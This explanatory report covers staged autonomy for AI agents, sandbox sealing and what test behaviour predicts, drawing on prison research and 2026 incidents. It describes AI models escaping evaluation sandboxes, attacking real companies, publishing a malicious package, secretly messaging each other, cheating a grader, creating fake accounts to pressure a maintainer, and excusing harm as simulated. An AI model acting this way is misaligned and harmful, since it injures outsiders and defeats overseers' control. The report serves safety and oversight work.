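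This makes it much less likely that an address contains somebody's secrets. OpenAI says this doesn't make the page itself trustworthy, and even an ordinary visit can reveal information. If the supplies agent suddenly looks up 80 desks on a furniture site, the site's owner may guess that the firm is about to expand.

The six agencies list outgoing network traffic among the actions that may need a person's approval, alongside system resets and the deletion of critical records. If a person had to approve every page the agent opens, they would get more requests than they could handle. A firm can avoid that by making sure the agent has nothing worth leaking when it first goes online.

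### Ways to define a stage

Once the list is in order, the firm has to divide it into stages. The best-known scale of agent autonomy is by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. It has five levels, each named after the part that the user plays:

| User's role | Who does what |
|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request |
| Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time |
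| Consultant | The agent leads but asks for the user's advice and preferences |
| Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential |
| Observer | The user can read the logs and press an emergency stop |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as something a developer chooses, separately from the agent's ability and its tools. They propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may work. The certificate would cover one combination of model, instructions, tools and surroundings, and the developer would have to renew it if any of these changed. A firm could sensibly attach the same renewal condition to its stages.

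As a way of ordering stages, though, the scale leaves out most of the inventory. It doesn't distinguish an unsupervised agent in a sandbox from one with the firm's bank login. The roles can also seem more protective than they are. Feng and colleagues observe that an agent that can earn money after one click from its user is about as risky as one that can earn it without the click.

IMDA simplifies these roles and adds a second dimension for the systems an agent can reach and what it can do there. It recommends widening access gradually, starting with experienced users, more secure tools, or lower-risk systems. GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital public services, did all three when it introduced two coding agents in October 2025. It began with its own staff and non-critical systems, and barred the agents from connecting to outside tools. Meanwhile, it built the logging and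 controls for a second phase, which will extend to other government agencies and then to contractors. IMDA doesn't report how many failures the first phase had, so the case shows that phasing is practical but not that it prevented harm.

Official advice differs on how much an agent should eventually be allowed to do. The six agencies would restrict agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. IMDA sets no such limit and lets each organisation decide how much risk it can accept. It suggests requiring approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as usual. Both say the organisation, not the agent, should always decide when approval is necessary. Neither cites a trial comparing different sets of stages.

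A firm must also choose whether to promote the whole agent or one skill at a time. *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, describes a system that promotes the whole agent. The system scores an agent from 0 to 100 on its last 50 actions and places it in one of four tiers. The lowest tier allows only reading and listing, and the highest gives full access, with checks afterwards. AWS offers the tiers as a template and reports no results from using them.

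An agent with a single score can earn it on easy work. If 48 of the supplies agent's last 50 actions were stock checks and two were orders, a high score is little evidence of whether it should handle refunds. Dayos avoids this problem by setting the agent's freedom separately for each type of request. Parole conditions can work similarly. The programme that Hawken and Kleiman proposed for released prisoners had separate limits on hours, visitors and cash.

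Even a skill can be too broad a category. Microsoft's engineers note that restarting a machine may be routine or disastrous, depending on the machine and whether the evidence of a fault is sound. For now, their agent can read freely, needs approval for every change and can't delete anything. They are building a separate program that would judge each proposed action by what it does, what it affects and how good the evidence is. It would let low-risk actions through and send the rest to a person. They call this the least settled part of their design.

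Granting permissions by skill also has a weakness, because two skills that passed separately may be dangerous together. It is probably best to grant permissions one skill at a time, but to check each stage's full set of skills for dangerous combinations, including any new skill before the agent receives it.

### Six stages for the supplies agent

On this basis, the firm could divide the supplies agent's powers into six stages. At the last stage, the firm would rely on a monitor, a program that reads the agent's actions or reasoning and flags or blocks some of them.

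| Stage | What the agent can do | New harm | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Uses simulated shops in a sealed sandbox | None outside, if the seal holds | Delete the sandbox and start again |
| 1 | Reads allowlisted supplier sites | Its requests reveal what the firm wants | Nobody can recall what a site has recorded |
| 2 | Drafts orders and emails, and a person approves each one | The person approves a bad order or a careless email | Cancel or return the order; follow the email with a correction |
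| 3 | Orders alone from allowlisted suppliers, within spending and volume limits | Small mistakes pile up before anyone looks | Cancel or return the goods; the limits cap the loss |
| 4 | Reads the open web, but needs approval for consequential acts | Strangers' pages steer it to fake shops or draw out data | The bank may recover a payment; leaked data stays leaked |
| 5 | Acts on the open internet while a monitor watches | It harms people who never dealt with the firm | Often only the other party can undo it |

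Stage 1 introduces the first harm that nobody can reverse, even though it looks low-risk. The firm can limit that harm by giving the agent an invented stock list and no real prices, so the agent has no secrets to give away. The firm can then see how the agent handles real websites, which are slower and messier than simulated ones.

At stage 2 the agent needs the real stock list and the firm's negotiated prices. It can still read supplier sites, as it could at stage 1, but a leak through a web address now matters more because it could expose this data. An approver who looks only at the draft orders wouldn't see the leak, so the firm also needs to check the agent's outgoing requests.

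At stage 3, a person no longer approves routine purchases, so the firm relies on limits instead. A limit of £300 per order isn't enough, because an agent could still spend £12,000 in a day by placing 40 orders. If the firm adds a weekly limit of £1,500 and someone reviews the orders every Friday, the agent can misspend at most £1,500 before a person checks. The firm also limits quantities, because £1,500 would still buy 375 reams of paper at £4 each. IMDA gives the example of an agent that invents a stock figure and may then reorder far too much or too little. Emails still need approval at this stage because they can't be taken back once sent.

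The limits should be built into the payment system, where the agent can't alter or overlook them. IMDA describes how Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, does this with its payroll agent. A manager sets the maximum transfer before each month's run, and separate secure hardware blocks anything outside the authorised terms, whatever the agent has concluded.

At stage 4 the agent can look for new suppliers anywhere, so anyone with a website can write something that it will read. Every purchase therefore needs a person's approval again, including orders from familiar suppliers that the agent could place alone at stage 3, because a page it reads in the morning might influence an ordinary toner order in the afternoon. Opening an account, uploading a file and sending an email also count as consequential.

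At stage 5 the agent can buy from strangers, negotiate with them and open accounts without asking. The firm can switch the agent off but can't cancel agreements it has already made with other people. The agent may also harm someone outside the deal, as in the case the Australian Signals Directorate reported, where an agent removed a customer from a waiting list. The firm can apologise and pay compensation, but only whoever runs the list can restore the customer's place.

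On Feng's scale, the person in charge is roughly an approver at stage 2, close to an observer at stage 3, an approver again at stage 4 and an observer at stage 5. Supervision tightens at stage 4 because the agent's reach has grown so much. A firm that ranked its stages by independence alone would put stage 4 before stage 3, and so expose the agent to the whole web before it had placed an order by itself.

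The firm also doesn't have to move the agent to the last stage. If it buys nearly everything from a dozen suppliers, stage 3 already saves most of the work, and an employee can find a new supplier the few times the firm needs one.

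## Sealing the sandbox and checking that it is sealed

Stage 0 of the supplies agent's schedule can't harm anyone outside the firm as long as the sandbox is closed. The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 began in test environments that were supposed to be closed.

### Tests with an open connection

Anthropic tests its models' hacking ability with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. In challenges built by Irregular, an Israeli startup that tests AI models for security risks, Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access. They did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company knew, Anthropic reported on July 30. The models ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's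 released products because the aim was to measure what they could do.

Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on its assigned target, a fictional company, then came across a real company with nearly the same name. It attacked the real company in four runs, reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, and in one run apparently deleted a user's account. In all four runs, it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, but this didn't make it stop.

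Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry for the fictional company to install. Fifteen real systems installed it in the hour or so before the registry removed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that scan new packages. One system leaked a login, which the model used to enter that firm's database. A third model, built for internal research, couldn't reach its target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the company as real.

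In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had accidentally cut off its own target, which made the challenge impossible. It tried to abandon the task, but the command failed because of a separate misconfiguration. It tried to give up seven more times. It also kept looking for the flag, and while doing so it entered an outsider's machine, changed the settings and read one person's private information. The session ended when the model used up its text budget.

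### Finding the runs that went wrong

Anthropic began its review on July 23, only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It stopped all its hacking tests the same day and found the first three incidents a day later. The review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and six of them had led to a break-in. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by July 30 had not noticed anything.

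The January case was missing because the first search, which Anthropic had run with an AI agent to save time, overlooked a batch of runs that also had internet access. Staff found the batch in August while assembling records for METR, which was preparing an independent investigation. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

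Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes cases such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe and their real-world impact minimal.

Reading a sample of the records would probably have missed the break-ins. A random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 4 percent chance of including any of the six, and a 95 percent chance would have required reading about 55,000. The break-ins were also hard to recognise. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns, in logs already full of attacks because attacking was the task.

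An open connection to the outside is much easier to find than a rare misuse of it. The connection exists from the start, whether or not an agent uses it, and a tester can detect it by trying to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox. A company should therefore test the seal on its first stage directly. A clean record from the agents is poor evidence that the sandbox is sealed, because most agents in an unsealed one would have a clean record too.

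### A closed sandbox that gave way

OpenAI's agents had no open internet connection, but they could reach one internal service, which they needed to install software packages. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) called the test environment "highly isolated", and a designer could easily have labelled it stage 0.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a very difficult test of hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in the package service and used it to reach the internet. They also used it to leave messages for one another, although each was supposed to work alone. From July 10, they used what they had shared to break into Hugging Face in search of answers to the test. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data.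 A few agents that saw the messages refused to take part.

Most of the agents had already got the correct flag by cheating. They had read about the public version of the test and concluded that the grader would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's grader did not check this, so the extra days of hacking did not raise their scores.

An inventory of the agents' powers would have listed installing software. To be complete, it would also have had to list passing messages and reaching the internet, which OpenAI had not intended to allow. The company had several chances to discover these powers. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and others getting forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym agents that were using the package service to exchange messages and move through the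 network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, according to OpenAI's technical report.

On July 4, the agents' heavy use knocked the service out. OpenAI removed their access, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed testing, but by July 8 agents had found another way to the internet. The leaders handling the outage hadn't understood the significance of the messages. The company began shutting the test down only after another alert on July 19. Over the following days, it initially denied the sandboxes all outside access, removed the package service from them, and shut down the family of research models behind most of the activity.

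Other developers had similar trouble. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models had also gained internet access through Irregular's misconfigured environment, and that one of them had attacked a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target. A Meta model got onto the internet from the same environment, according to the OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), an automatically written entry in a database of AI incidents. Google confirmed that its models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). However, METR's (2026) initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

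### Anthropic's checklist

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026), Anthropic concedes that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It searched the records of its own sandboxes and found no escapes to outside systems, but it did find various misconfigurations that models had used. It then set out a procedure for running hacking tests, which it follows and asks its partners to follow.

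**No network by default.** The test runs in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the service that runs the model. The key to that service stays outside the sandbox, where the agent can't take it. One advantage of this default is that a forgotten setting gives the agent too little access, so the test fails and somebody investigates. If the sandbox were open by default, the same mistake would give the agent too much access while the test appeared to work.

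Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers have it, and a test without it may understate the danger. Anthropic allows exceptions to the no-internet default, but for unreleased models it first wants to establish with the tester whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds.

Testers verify the configuration before each evaluation, because a sandbox that was sealed last month may not be sealed today. OpenAI observes that gaps often result from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. Changes outside the sandbox can also create gaps. Irregular normally checks that its fictional companies don't share names with real ones, but it missed an obscure website, and anyone can register a matching address after the check. Testers can avoid this problem by using web addresses ending in ".test", which internet standards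 reserve so that nobody can own them, but these addresses make it obvious to the agent that the site is fake.

Verifying the configuration would have exposed the open connection in Irregular's environment but not the unknown flaws in OpenAI's package service, so Anthropic also wants the model to attack the sandbox before the real test. The model first examines the configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, and it is told to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, there is no internet connection, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first.

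Anthropic recommends testing the sandbox for escapes at length, since an evaluation may involve thousands of runs. Suppose an agent escapes on average once in every 1,000 attempts. If the attempts are independent, a tester who makes 300 attempts has a 74 percent chance of seeing no escape, but an evaluation of 5,000 runs will almost certainly include at least one.

**Tasks that can be solved.** Testers confirm that each challenge has a solution, because an agent with an impossible task tends to look for one elsewhere. The incidents support this step more than any other. The Opus 4.6 model had broken its own target, and the research model couldn't reach its target. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. Those 198 were 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the Hugging Face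 incident. Some may have had solutions that the models couldn't find, so a very hard task may be nearly as risky as an impossible one.

The supplies agent could face the same difficulty if its simulated shop has run out of toner. The firm should make sure that the shop works and that the agent can report failure and stop. The firm should also test the stop command, since Opus 4.6 had one that didn't work.

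Every prompt should state which targets and actions the test allows and where the network boundary lies. Anthropic wants the boundary phrased as "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". If the seal fails, the instruction still applies, but the factual claim becomes false, and an agent that relies on it may misread what it finds. Mythos 5, for example, saw the year 2026 on real systems and took it as evidence that they were staged.

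In July, Anthropic thought it likely that a clear statement of scope would have kept Claude off the internet. That may be optimistic, because when Anthropic later replayed parts of the runs, a reminder about scope lost much of its effect within three turns. Models also strayed in a British government test whose prompt had named some systems as off limits. A written boundary is worth including because it takes only a sentence, but the sandbox has to contain the model even if the model ignores that boundary.

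A live monitor watches the test, including network traffic, and alerts a person and ends the run if the model goes out of scope. Before the incidents, Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The runs that led to break-ins lasted 10 to 34 hours, which left time to intervene, but the one from January went unnoticed until August.

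The monitor has to be given the scope of the particular exercise. Irregular found that most existing monitors also flag a model's legitimate attacks, which makes them almost useless in a hacking test. Someone must also have clear orders about what to do with an alert, as OpenAI's experience in June showed, when the run continued despite an alert. OpenAI now expects people who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

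Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to these practices. These partners test models in their least restricted form, using tests that encourage persistence, and repeat those tests thousands of times. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls the incidents a problem in the "evaluation supply chain". A fault in one environment affected three developers, which supports that view.

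A commitment may not prevent another misunderstanding, though. Anthropic and Irregular already had a shared plan, but they had different ideas of what it said about the internet. It would be safer for the partner to run the connection test inside the sandbox and send the developer the result before the model starts.

Anthropic wrote the list for hacking tests and does not apply it to customers who use its safeguarded models. An office-supplies firm does not need a second sandbox, but it could write a short script that tries to open a real shop's website, email an outside address and log in to the real finance system. If any of these attempts succeeded, the script would keep the agent from starting. It would take perhaps a day to build and would catch the sort of mistake that Anthropic and Irregular made.

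### Faulty operation or a faulty model

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment (the model's tendency to act as its developers intend). Its prompts had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access and asked it to break into something, so Claude arguably had good reason to treat whatever it found as part of the exercise. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the most recent of the three it had examined by then, stopped once it recognised a real target.

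A month later, Anthropic described the incidents as a failure of both operational security and alignment. On September 9, it revised its first answer more fully, saying it regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. After examining the runs in more depth, it identified biased reasoning and recklessness in the models. Biased reasoning meant interpreting evidence to justify carrying on, and recklessness meant being willing to keep pursuing the task even when this could hurt someone.

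The original transcripts alone give considerable support to the revision. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its package on the real internet would be an actual attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, but never seriously tested that conclusion. Opus 4.7 recognised that a company was real and attacked it anyway, assuming it was part of the exercise, so a belief in a simulation can't excuse it. It did not check whether anyone had given permission.

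Irregular thinks the episode reveals nothing notable about any one model's abilities or behaviour. It says the site that shared a name with its fictional target was so poorly protected that most leading models could have broken in. The attacks on that site were basic, so Irregular is convincing about ability, but less so about behaviour, because models in much the same position did different things. The research model stopped when it recognised a real target, and another model repeatedly tried to quit. Anthropic rightly cautions that a few isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. The research model may also have stopped by chance, since it usually carried on when Anthropic replayed that moment.

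The companies also have an interest in attributing the problem to a misconfiguration, which is cheaper to fix than a model and less embarrassing to a developer that sells the model. Anthropic's later account is more credible than the first because it went against that interest. In it, the company traced part of the problem to one of its own choices. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises designed to teach the model to respect boundaries and another without them. Employees found the second version more usable, and the company released it. Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and contributed to the model's unusually poor conduct.

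The OpenAI incident is harder to blame on operational failures alone, because the agents had to get past a working barrier to reach anyone. OpenAI calls their behaviour misaligned and attributes it partly to training that had rewarded complicated forms of cheating. But the company had also run the test without its usual safeguards and monitors, and its staff had let the run continue after the June alert.

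Both explanations can be true, and they call for different repairs. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, so sealing the sandbox would have been enough to protect the victims. A network setting is also far easier to verify than a model's judgement, which is a good reason to start with the sandbox. But a sealed sandbox only keeps a reckless agent away from other people. If the supplies agent got out of stage 0 and ordered real toner, the firm could close the connection that afternoon, but before giving the agent access to a real supplier's website, it would still need to find out why the agent had carried on.

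## What good conduct in a test says about conduct outside it

Besides protecting outsiders, a sandbox is supposed to show the firm how its supplies agent will behave outside it. Some prisons try something similar by letting people live under conditions closer to ordinary life before release.

### Two open prisons

Illinois opened a prison of this kind at Kewanee in 2017, for men with one to four years left to serve. Residents could walk around without an escort and choose courses in subjects such as money management and computing. By mid-2019 Kewanee had received nearly 3,000 applications but had room for only 237 men, so officials chose among eligible applicants at random. *Prisons as Schools for Change* (Golden, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared 277 men who were offered a place with 274 who weren't. Of those offered a place, 93 percent moved to Kewanee, compared with 7 percent of the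 others.

Among the 459 men who had been out for at least three years, 25.1 percent of those without an offer had returned to prison within three years of release. The rate among those with an offer was 4 percentage points higher after adjustment, which is not a statistically significant difference. With so few men, the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 12, so Kewanee may still have helped a little. The pandemic overlapped with the study and may also have hidden a benefit by lowering returns in both groups.

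The trial measured whether Kewanee changed people, but its entry rules mean it also offers some evidence on whether good conduct in prison predicts good conduct after release. To qualify, a man needed six months without a serious disciplinary offence, and staff turned away applicants who blamed others for their crimes. About a quarter of the men who met these conditions were back in prison within three years. They had all scored as moderate or high risk, and six months of good conduct did not eliminate that risk.

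The results from Bollate, an open prison near Milan, are more encouraging. Its residents spend 10 to 12 hours a day outside their cells, compared with about 4 in most nearby prisons, and they run a restaurant that serves the public. Mastrobuoni and Terlizzese (2021), in *Leave the Door Open?*, studied about 1,500 men whom overcrowded prisons had sent there. Those prisons worked down a list in order of conviction date, so the time a man spent at Bollate depended largely on the length of the queue and on when places came free. For men serving the same total time, being due to spend a year at Bollate instead of in a closed prison cut reimprisonment within three years by about 6 percentage points, from an average of about 40 percent. Actually spending the year there cut it by 10.5 points.

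Contact with the outside world may explain only part of why Bollate did better. Kewanee's residents moved freely within the walls, while Bollate also let some men out to work, and more of them the longer they stayed. But the men from overcrowded prisons spent an average of only 0.24 percent of their days outside, less than one day a year, and they seem to have benefited about as much as the men Bollate had picked for itself, who went out six times as often. Mastrobuoni and Terlizzese suspect that letting the men make their own decisions inside the prison also helped.

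The two prisons also held different men. Those in the Kewanee trial were typically serving sentences of 12 to 13 years, while the men sent to Bollate from overcrowded prisons served 17 months on average, often for petty crimes. Bollate cut reimprisonment by only 2 or 3 percentage points among violent men and among the quarter of men most likely to return to prison. The Kewanee trial may have failed because it selected men whom this kind of prison helps least.

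Bollate prison may have helped people mature, but an agent with a fixed model won't mature in an open stage, so the firm mainly needs to know whether conduct inside predicts conduct outside. At Bollate, conduct inside predicted rather little. Only five of the 9,318 people who spent time there between 2000 and 2009 escaped, yet about 40 percent of the men in the study were back in prison within three years of release.

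Golden and colleagues also interviewed 21 former Kewanee residents, most of whom had stayed out of prison. Many praised the courses, but when asked what had shaped their lives since release, they most often mentioned family support. One man's mother had a car waiting for him. Staff at Kewanee could not observe how a man would cope without a home or a car, because he needed neither while he lived there.

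### Rule-breaking inside and crime outside

A bad record in prison is a better guide to the future than a good one. *The correlation between prison misconduct and reoffending* (Płochocka and Nomikos, 2026) linked the disciplinary records of 38,669 people in England and Wales to their later convictions and cautions. People found guilty of breaking a prison rule during a six-month period had 2.5 times the odds of reoffending within two years of release. Among people with similar risk scores, the odds were about 1.6 times as high, so a large part of the link reflects risks officials could already see. *Does Inmate Behavior Affect Post-Release Offending?* (Cochran, Mears and colleagues, 2014) matched rule-breakers in Florida with similar prisoners and also found that the rule-breakers, especially the violent ones, were more likely to reoffend.

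Rule-breaking predicts reoffending less decisively than an odds ratio of 2.5 suggests. The counts in the English and Welsh study imply that about 60 percent of the rule-breakers reoffended, compared with 38 percent of people with a clean record and 45 percent of everyone. Learning that someone had broken a rule would therefore raise the estimated chance of reoffending by 15 percentage points, while learning that they hadn't would lower it by only 7. More than half of those who reoffended had a clean record for the six months.

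Some of those clean records were probably undeserved, because a guilty finding depends on staff noticing an offence and pursuing it. Płochocka and Nomikos suggest using misconduct as an early sign of whether a rehabilitation programme works, but they did not test how well misconduct predicts what a particular person will do.

### When an agent suspects a test

A prisoner knows he is in prison, but an agent has to work out from text whether its surroundings are real. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the research model used about 50,000 tokens (fragments of words) reasoning about this. It noticed a genuine security certificate, which suggested it was on the real internet, but also a suspiciously fast reply from one server, which suggested a fake. It wrongly concluded that somebody had built a replica of the entire internet.

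Training may encourage that mistake. Developers train agents largely in simulations, so an agent that guesses during training that it is in one is usually right. Anthropic found a training episode in which Mythos 5 bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was only in a sandbox. The model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour this way in about 0.025 percent of its training episodes.

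An agent that suspects it is being tested may become more careful, which hides faults that would appear in real work. Or it may become less careful because it thinks nobody can get hurt, and so behave worse in the test than it would with real people.

A test of Mythos 5 shows how hard it is to tell whether such a suspicion is sincere. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the model a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. The model exceeded the exercise's limits in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

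In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the exercise as a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. Its claim that the targets were simulated therefore seems to be at least partly an excuse. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

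AISI (2026) reported that newer Claude models attacked less often in these simulations, but their outputs also more often described the situation as a test. The drop in attacks could come from better training or from the models behaving better when they detect a test. AISI and Anthropic disagree about the reason, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

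One experiment supports the training explanation. Anthropic took a partly trained version of Mythos 5 and gave it more exercises in respecting boundaries than the released model had received. On a scale from 1 to 10 for biased reasoning, the partly trained version averaged about 5.2, the released model 4.1 and the version with extra exercises 2.8. Since the last two had the same starting point, the extra exercises probably lowered the score. But Anthropic measured all three in simulations, so the exercises could also have taught the model how to behave in a test.

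### Replaying the incidents

Anthropic also investigated what might have stopped the models during the incidents. It took the record of an incident up to a chosen moment, edited what the model had just read or written, and let the model continue from there many times.

| Model | What Anthropic changed | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real | Said it might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%, but kept acting outside the sandbox in about 45% either way |
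| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating that the server was on the public internet | Never uploaded its malicious package by the original route, but looked for a simulated route in 22% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company was long established | Acted against the company in 67%, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice forbidding access | Acted against the company in 23%, mostly by only reading |
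| Opus 4.7 | Added an operator's note forbidding access | Never acted against the company |
| Research model | Replaced the real company's name with an invented one | Never backed off, compared with 5.5% before |
| Research model | Began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real | Always backed off |

Hints that the target was real had little effect on Mythos 5 or Opus 4.7, while a plain statement or prohibition usually stopped them. Mythos 5 could interpret the hints. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, the copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly said the evidence came from real systems in only about 1 percent of its actions.

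These results make it risky to generalise from one setting to another. If a single sentence can change whether an agent attacks, good conduct in a sandbox that contains the sentence is weak evidence of how the agent will behave in a workplace without it.

Anthropic then built a simulated hacking exercise that the model had to work through from the beginning and could solve only by going outside the permitted limits. Another AI program ran the environment and tried to provoke bad behaviour. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person, in 82 percent of runs. Two newer models did so less often, Opus 5 in 31 percent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent.

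The results were different on ordinary programming tasks that an agent could not finish without testing or breaking the sandbox's boundary. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59 percent of runs and Opus 5 in 15 percent, while Mythos 5.1 almost never tried. A company that used only the programming test could have concluded that Mythos 5.1 was safe, although the model did severe harm in a third of the hacking runs.

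Anthropic concedes that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. In testing, the version of Mythos 5 that it later released did slightly worse than the alternative, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs. The audits had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no permitted solution. Anthropic has now added one.

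### Why a simulation can't settle the matter

In every run of the simulated hacking exercise where Mythos 5 did severe harm, it had described some or all of the situation as fake. In 76 percent of those runs, it treated the whole environment as a simulation. In the rest, it accepted that the computer systems were real but said the people it dealt with were bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also did severe harm only after saying that the environment was simulated. Such claims were true in this exercise, although they had been false during the real incidents.

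Suppose one model would hurt real people whenever it could persuade itself that they were fake. Another would never hurt a real person, but recognises the simulation and treats it as a game. Both could carry out the same simulated attacks, and only their treatment of real people would distinguish them. Good conduct in a test is just as ambiguous, because it could come from a considerate model or from one that suspects an examiner is watching.

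Asking the model doesn't settle the question either. When Anthropic stopped Mythos 5 partway through the incident and asked whether it might be doing real harm, the model answered yes in 13 percent of cases, and in 27 percent when told that the operators would not read its answer.

A more convincing simulation would reduce the doubt about how the model will behave outside the test, but to remove it entirely, the testers would have to let the model act on real people, which the sandbox exists to prevent.

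A simulation also can't show how often a model will misbehave in real work. Mythos 5 did severe harm in most runs of the simulation, but only a tiny share of the real test runs in Anthropic's first review led to a break-in. The simulation put the model straight into a rare kind of trap, and the program running the simulation pushed the model to misbehave. Anthropic says it does not know how often such traps arise in ordinary use.

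### Acting on the result

A firm has good reason to stop if an agent behaves badly in a sandbox, but only weak reason to skip the next stage if it behaves well. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad conduct as important evidence even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation. This is sensible, because Mythos 5 also reasoned that it was in a simulation when it was on the real internet.

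A worked example shows why good and bad results deserve different weight. Suppose one in five agents of some type would act recklessly in real work. A sandbox test catches only 30 percent of them, because the others recognise the test or never meet the situation that sets them off. It also wrongly fails 2 percent of the sound agents. The table compares this test with one that catches 90 percent, and with the prison figures from England and Wales.

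| Chance of later trouble | Before the evidence | After a clean record | After a bad record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoners in England and Wales | 45% | 38% | 60% |
| Agents, if the test catches 30% of reckless ones | 20% | 15% | 79% |
| Agents, if the test catches 90% of reckless ones | 20% | 2% | 92% |

With the weaker test, a failure raises the chance that the agent is reckless from 20 to 79 percent, but a pass lowers it only to 15 percent. Repeating the test may not help. If reckless agents pass because they recognise the test, they will probably recognise it again, and the chance could still be close to 15 percent after another thousand clean runs. The firm would learn more from a different kind of test.

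Stopping needn't mean discarding the agent, because a flaw in the test can cause a bad result. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the human messages in its simulations may have read as machine-written, which would have given the model good reason to think they were fake. Suppose the supplies agent orders 5,000 staplers from a simulated seller called Shop A. The firm could make the shop more realistic, state the spending limit clearly and try again. If the agent then orders sensibly, the firm should find out which change made the difference. If it was the stated limit, every later stage needs one too. The firm shouldn't simply keep adjusting the test until the agent passes.

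A good test result is better evidence about some faults than about others. An agent that confuses boxes of paper with single reams will probably do so whether or not it suspects a test, so a clean record in the sandbox is fair evidence that it can count stock. The same record is much weaker evidence of what the agent will do when it can't complete an order honestly.

### The case for better tests

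Defenders of sandbox testing can reply that Anthropic's audits failed because they were poor tests, and that realistic tests find problems early without endangering anyone. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) supports this view. It describes a test setting whose records none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from those of real use, and an agent that can't recognise a test has no special reason to behave better in it.

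Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise also supports the reply. Anthropic found Mythos 5's conduct the most worrying in the real incidents, and in the exercise Mythos 5 did severe harm more than twice as often as any other model. Running the exercise before releasing Mythos 5 would have given Anthropic a clear warning.

But Anthropic designed that exercise after the incidents, when it already knew what to test for. Souly likewise lists the range of scenarios and models' awareness of being tested among the limitations of the AISI work. Later models may also recognize tests that today's models do not.

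Testers can rely less on guesswork by starting from real events. Anthropic did this by placing nine models at decisive moments in the records of the actual incidents. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 generally held back more often than older models. But at the point where the research model had started attacking its target's neighbours, Opus 5 nearly always went ahead, a weakness that an average score could have hidden. The replays were still artificial, because each model continued another model's work and Anthropic usually examined only its next step.

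The supplies firm could build its sandbox from two years of its own orders and supplier emails, including late deliveries, wrong invoices and any attempted frauds. Whenever it changed the model, it could replay the cases that had caused trouble before. This would probably catch more faults than testing in an invented shop with perfect suppliers.

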